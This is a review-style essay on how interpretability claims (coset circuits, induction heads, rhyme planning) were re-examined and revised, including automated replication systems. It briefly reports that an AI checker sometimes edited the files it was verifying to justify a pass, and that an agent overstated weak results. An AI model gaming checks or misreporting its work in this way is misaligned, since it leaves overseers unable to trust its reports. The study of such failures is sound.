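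Lan and colleagues use this dispute as their opening argument for continuous review, and blame inconsistent methods for the conflict. That seems only partly right. Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the task and the architecture, and both sides of the dispute agreed on much of the evidence. They mainly disagreed about which explanation it supported.

### Interventions that both explanations predicted

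Stander and colleagues tested their coset account with interventions, which usually count as stronger evidence than correlations. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no non-trivial proper subgroups, so these networks can't contain a coset circuit.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
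|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons output the absolute value of their total | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention also reduced the error in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had described the reduction as a strange property that matrix multiplication doesn't predict, but it doesn't require cosets either. Different results from the interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their success was weak evidence for it because they turn out the same in networks without cosets.

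### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues needed a test that could distinguish a complete explanation from a partial one, and used a method called compact proofs. A compact proof guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. For S5, a computer could get the exact accuracy by trying all 14,400 inputs. This is impossible for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs. A good explanation should provide a shortcut:

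1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer beats its closest rival in the idealised network.
3. Calculate how far the differences between the real and the idealised network could reduce this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get all of these right.

Suppose the right answer leads by 6 in the idealised network. If the differences between the idealised and real networks could reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network's answer is certainly right. If they could reduce it by as much as 7, the proof gives no guarantee for that input, although the real network may still be right.

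The shortcut comes from step 2. In the circuits that Wu and colleagues describe, the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so one run of the idealised network is enough. Step 3 compares the idealised network with the real weights, so a false explanation produces a low bound rather than a false guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, in which a good explanation gives a tighter bound, a shorter proof, or both.

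Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. Computing each accuracy bound took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. Most bounds were close to 100% or 0%, and the average was 50.4%. The proof based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

Many of the networks with poor bounds turned out, on inspection, to differ from the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all neurons in a circuit varied between them. In others, some of the 25 pairs had no neuron. For the 55 networks without either problem, the average bound was 91.7%. That figure makes the explanation look somewhat better than it should, because the search for these problems came after the failed proofs were known. But the networks in which the vector varied also tended to have higher errors and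 larger weights, which is independent evidence that they were different.

A high bound is strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters for accuracy, but a low one is much harder to interpret. Whoever writes the proof has to make worst-case assumptions about everything the explanation leaves out, and these may be too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues accept that this may have happened with the coset account. The 0% bound therefore means that nobody has turned cosets into a useful guarantee, but the coset pattern may still be important.

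The method also remains limited to small networks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle is that such proofs, which researchers have so far written by hand, are hard to write.

### Claims that reach beyond the models tested

The S5 dispute concerned identical networks. More often, a claim loses support when someone tests it on a different model.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. Unusually, the paper included a table that graded its evidence by the size of the claim and the kind of model.

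"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models as strong and causal, because disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For small models with MLPs, it reported strong causal evidence that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium evidence that they account for most of it. It had no ablations for large models and rated the evidence there as medium. That evidence was largely correlational, since induction heads form during the same short phase of training in which in-context learning suddenly improves.

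Yin and Steinhardt provided ablations for larger models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), comparing induction heads with function vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as translating into French. In the 12 language models they studied, success at learning from examples depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

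The claim about large models therefore lost support where the 2022 table had rated it weakest, while the claim about small attention-only models was unaffected. Part of the conflict also comes from different definitions of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones, whereas Yin and Steinhardt were mainly interested in accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples. Induction heads could matter much more for the first than for the second.

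Ortu and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and studied whether they recall "Apple" or copy "Google". They concluded that a few attention heads largely determine which word the model outputs, by promoting or suppressing the copied word. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results on the original models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B, but found that the heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. One head in that model contributed strongly to copying, but the contributions to recalling the fact were spread over many heads.

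Changing the prompts also weakened the result. When the second sentence became a question instead of a repetition, the logit of the copied word fell markedly. Ortu and colleagues had changed the heads' attention to favour the fact. This didn't work for topics that were rare in the original dataset, and two topics made up more than half of that dataset.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found that the data didn't match its description. Ortu and colleagues had said that the models complete every sentence correctly when the misleading statement is absent, but GPT-2 Small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia for 9,137. The main findings held after Dotsinski's team filtered the data properly.

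### Planning ahead in rhymed verse

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

They then suppressed these features and added one for "green", which changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. They reported finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems, which might mean that their tools missed some features or that the model doesn't always plan.

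The model and the tools were private, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment exactly. In September 2026, Jacopin tested the idea on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights (*Planning or Improvisation?*). To find features, Jacopin used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate a model's MLPs using sparse features that can affect several later layers. The study splits the original result into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there.

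#### One effective position

The first claim held up. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention worked at only one position. In a larger analysis of 444 pairs of prompts and injected features, 247 had a detectable effect, which was always greatest at the same position. But this position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme.

Pushing a model towards a word just before it writes the next word can change its output even if the model doesn't plan. Random features also had their greatest effect at the last token, although the effect was far smaller. So a graph like the original, flat except for one spike, can appear without planning. The evidence for planning in Claude is the spike's location at the line break, several words before the rhyme.

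The effects also varied widely in size. In two of the seven combinations, the probability of the new word rose to 0.48 and 0.85, enough to change what the model writes. In the other five it stayed below 0.01. For one model, injecting a different feature for the same purpose changed the effect from 3.5 times the starting probability to 33,860 times. Lindsey and colleagues didn't publish the strength of their intervention, so Jacopin had to try eight strengths, and the best one varied by a factor of 25 across combinations.

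#### The line break

These prompts ended just before the rhyme, so the models had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore also let the models write the whole last line and intervened at the line break before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme hardly changed. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

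Whether there was any effect on the rhyme depends on how one counts:

| Lines counted as a changed rhyme | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Last word is in the same rhyme group as "around" | 21 of 720 | 38 of 720 |
| Same, but the last word isn't "around" itself | 17 of 720 | 23 of 720 |
| Same, but "around" appears nowhere in the line | 17 of 720 | 0 of 720 |

The first row overstates the effect because it includes lines that repeat the injected word. The increase in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. Jacopin takes the fall in the last row as a sign that the intervention removes rhymes the model would have produced without it. But only 17 of the 720 lines lack "around", so a count close to zero was almost inevitable. The second row is the most informative, and an effect near 70% would have been obvious in any of the rows.

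Jacopin also ran a test that didn't depend on finding the right features. It used two poems that differ only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin copied all the activations at the line break from one poem into the other, then let Gemma write the fourth line. The line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copied activations. The difference could be due to chance, and the test was sensitive enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the line break differed between the poems, so they held some information about the rhyme, but Gemma didn't seem to use it to choose the rhyme. Only Gemma rhymed reliably enough for this test.

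#### Features for the planned word

Jacopin also checked every active feature for signs of the coming rhyme. In the study's own figures, such features were slightly more common at the line break than in the middle of a line in three of the seven combinations, for example 0.758% against 0.692%. Jacopin nevertheless reports that they were never more common at the line break. None of the differences is large enough to suggest a plan.

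The results lower confidence that small models plan rhymes at the line break. They provide little evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin estimates to be 100 to 1,000 times larger. Jacopin reports that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found rhyme planning in Qwen3 models, and that it became stronger with size. The size at which planning starts is therefore still unknown. Jacopin describes the claims about the line break as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

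That wording replaced an earlier version's conclusion that the small models improvise. Reviewers objected that failing to find a plan doesn't establish improvisation. The earlier version's line-writing test used one prompt and 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish almost no effect from one of nearly 40%. One of its secondary results, a drop in Llama's normal rhymes, disappeared in the larger test. In related earlier work, Jacopin also reported that three rhyme features were active at the last token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, but the program had read the activations from the wrong place in the network, and the correct values were all zero.

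### Re-running studies systematically

These re-examinations all took experts a lot of work. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduced MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads an interpretability study, runs its code and tries to repeat the results. It answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, the results are reproducible, and the findings carry over to new models or data.

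The team tested it in February 2026 on 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of these, 10 replicating known results and 10 answering open questions. The other 10 were code repositories by human researchers. Three human experts, all co-authors of the paper, split the projects between them and checked each one with the same list.

MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on more than 80% of the answers. Chance could account for much of this, since two reviewers who each failed a random 25% of the items would agree 62.5% of the time. The individual problems are more informative. The experts found 87, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of these plus another 51. If all 138 problems are real, MechEvalAgent found 86% of them and the experts found 63%. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, which suggests that most of the problems are real.

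The experts also had the code and were supposed to run it, so the 51 extra problems don't measure what running it adds. The experts had one attempt at each project, while MechEvalAgent had three and counted a problem found in any of them. The better comparison is with two restricted versions of the same system, one that saw only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%. They failed too many items, probably because they couldn't check them. Running the code therefore made the system much more reliable, but Bai and colleagues don't report what share of the problems required it.

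Some of the problems would have been hard to spot from a report alone. One agent's study of how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but the replication got 0.72. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. In another project, an agent asked to replicate the IOI circuit wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit recovered −4.2% of the model's performance. In a third, disabling the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components.

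More than 90% of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. The checklist includes minor faults such as repetitive code, and many failures came from missing packages or files, so these figures don't mean that most of the findings are wrong. The system also needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to be checking in order to justify a pass.

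A harder test is to give a system only the claim and let it design the experiment. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, did this in August 2026 with 16 recent interpretability papers. Their system, also called Mechanist, couldn't see the papers or their code. Three human experts scored how soundly it had carried out each reproduction, with these averages:

| What the experts scored | Mechanist |
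|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiment | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 points lower. In one case it replaced the method the experiment required with a more familiar one, and in another it used a fixed intervention strength, whereas Mechanist had tuned the strength on separate data. Jacopin's results show that choices like these can decide whether a reproduction succeeds.

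These scores of 80 to 90% measure the quality of the work, not the share of claims that held up. A careful experiment that contradicts the original paper can score highly if it comes with a plausible explanation for the difference. A researcher using such a system to update credences would need the result for each claim as well as the score. A failed reproduction would then lower the credence more if the experts had rated the experiment as sound.

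### Signs that a claim might be revised

The original papers behind several of these revisions contained warning signs. The clearest was that a rival explanation would have produced the same evidence. The logits in the S5 networks were consistent with both matrix multiplication and cosets, and a single spike in a graph was consistent with both planning and a last-minute push. The coset interventions had the same weakness, as the 53-hour clock showed.

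Another sign that a finding might be revised was a gap in the middle of its explanation. Chughtai and colleagues described what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out but, as Wu and colleagues point out, treated the step in between as a black box. Later work revised that part of the explanation.

In other cases, the original researchers had pointed out the weakness themselves. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as weaker for large models than for small ones, and Lindsey and colleagues reported finding planned words in only half of the poems. People citing a result can easily leave out such caveats, so it is worth checking the original paper before relying on a broad version of a claim.

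Undocumented choices, such as the strength of an intervention or the number of examples, are a less specific warning sign, because they make a result harder to check without showing that it is wrong. The mislabelled prompts in the study by Ortu and colleagues were a serious fault, but its main findings on the original models survived.

Warning signs are also easy to find once the outcome is known. The IOI study had one, since it left the MLPs unexplained, yet its list of heads held up fairly well on new kinds of prompts. To know how well a sign predicts revision, we would have to count the claims that had it and still held up.

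These cases can't show how often interpretability findings fail, because people re-examine claims that are famous, disputed or easy to test. Suppose researchers re-examine 40 of 200 published claims and find that 20 need revision. That is 50% of the claims they checked, but the rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the other 160. The projects in the MechEvalAgent and Mechanist studies weren't random samples of published claims either.

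A better estimate would require drawing claims at random from the literature and recording each one's warning signs before re-running the experiments. If 30 of 100 sampled claims needed revision, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough for researchers to set a reasonable starting credence for a new claim. Systems like MechEvalAgent could make this work practical if experts checked a sample of their verdicts.
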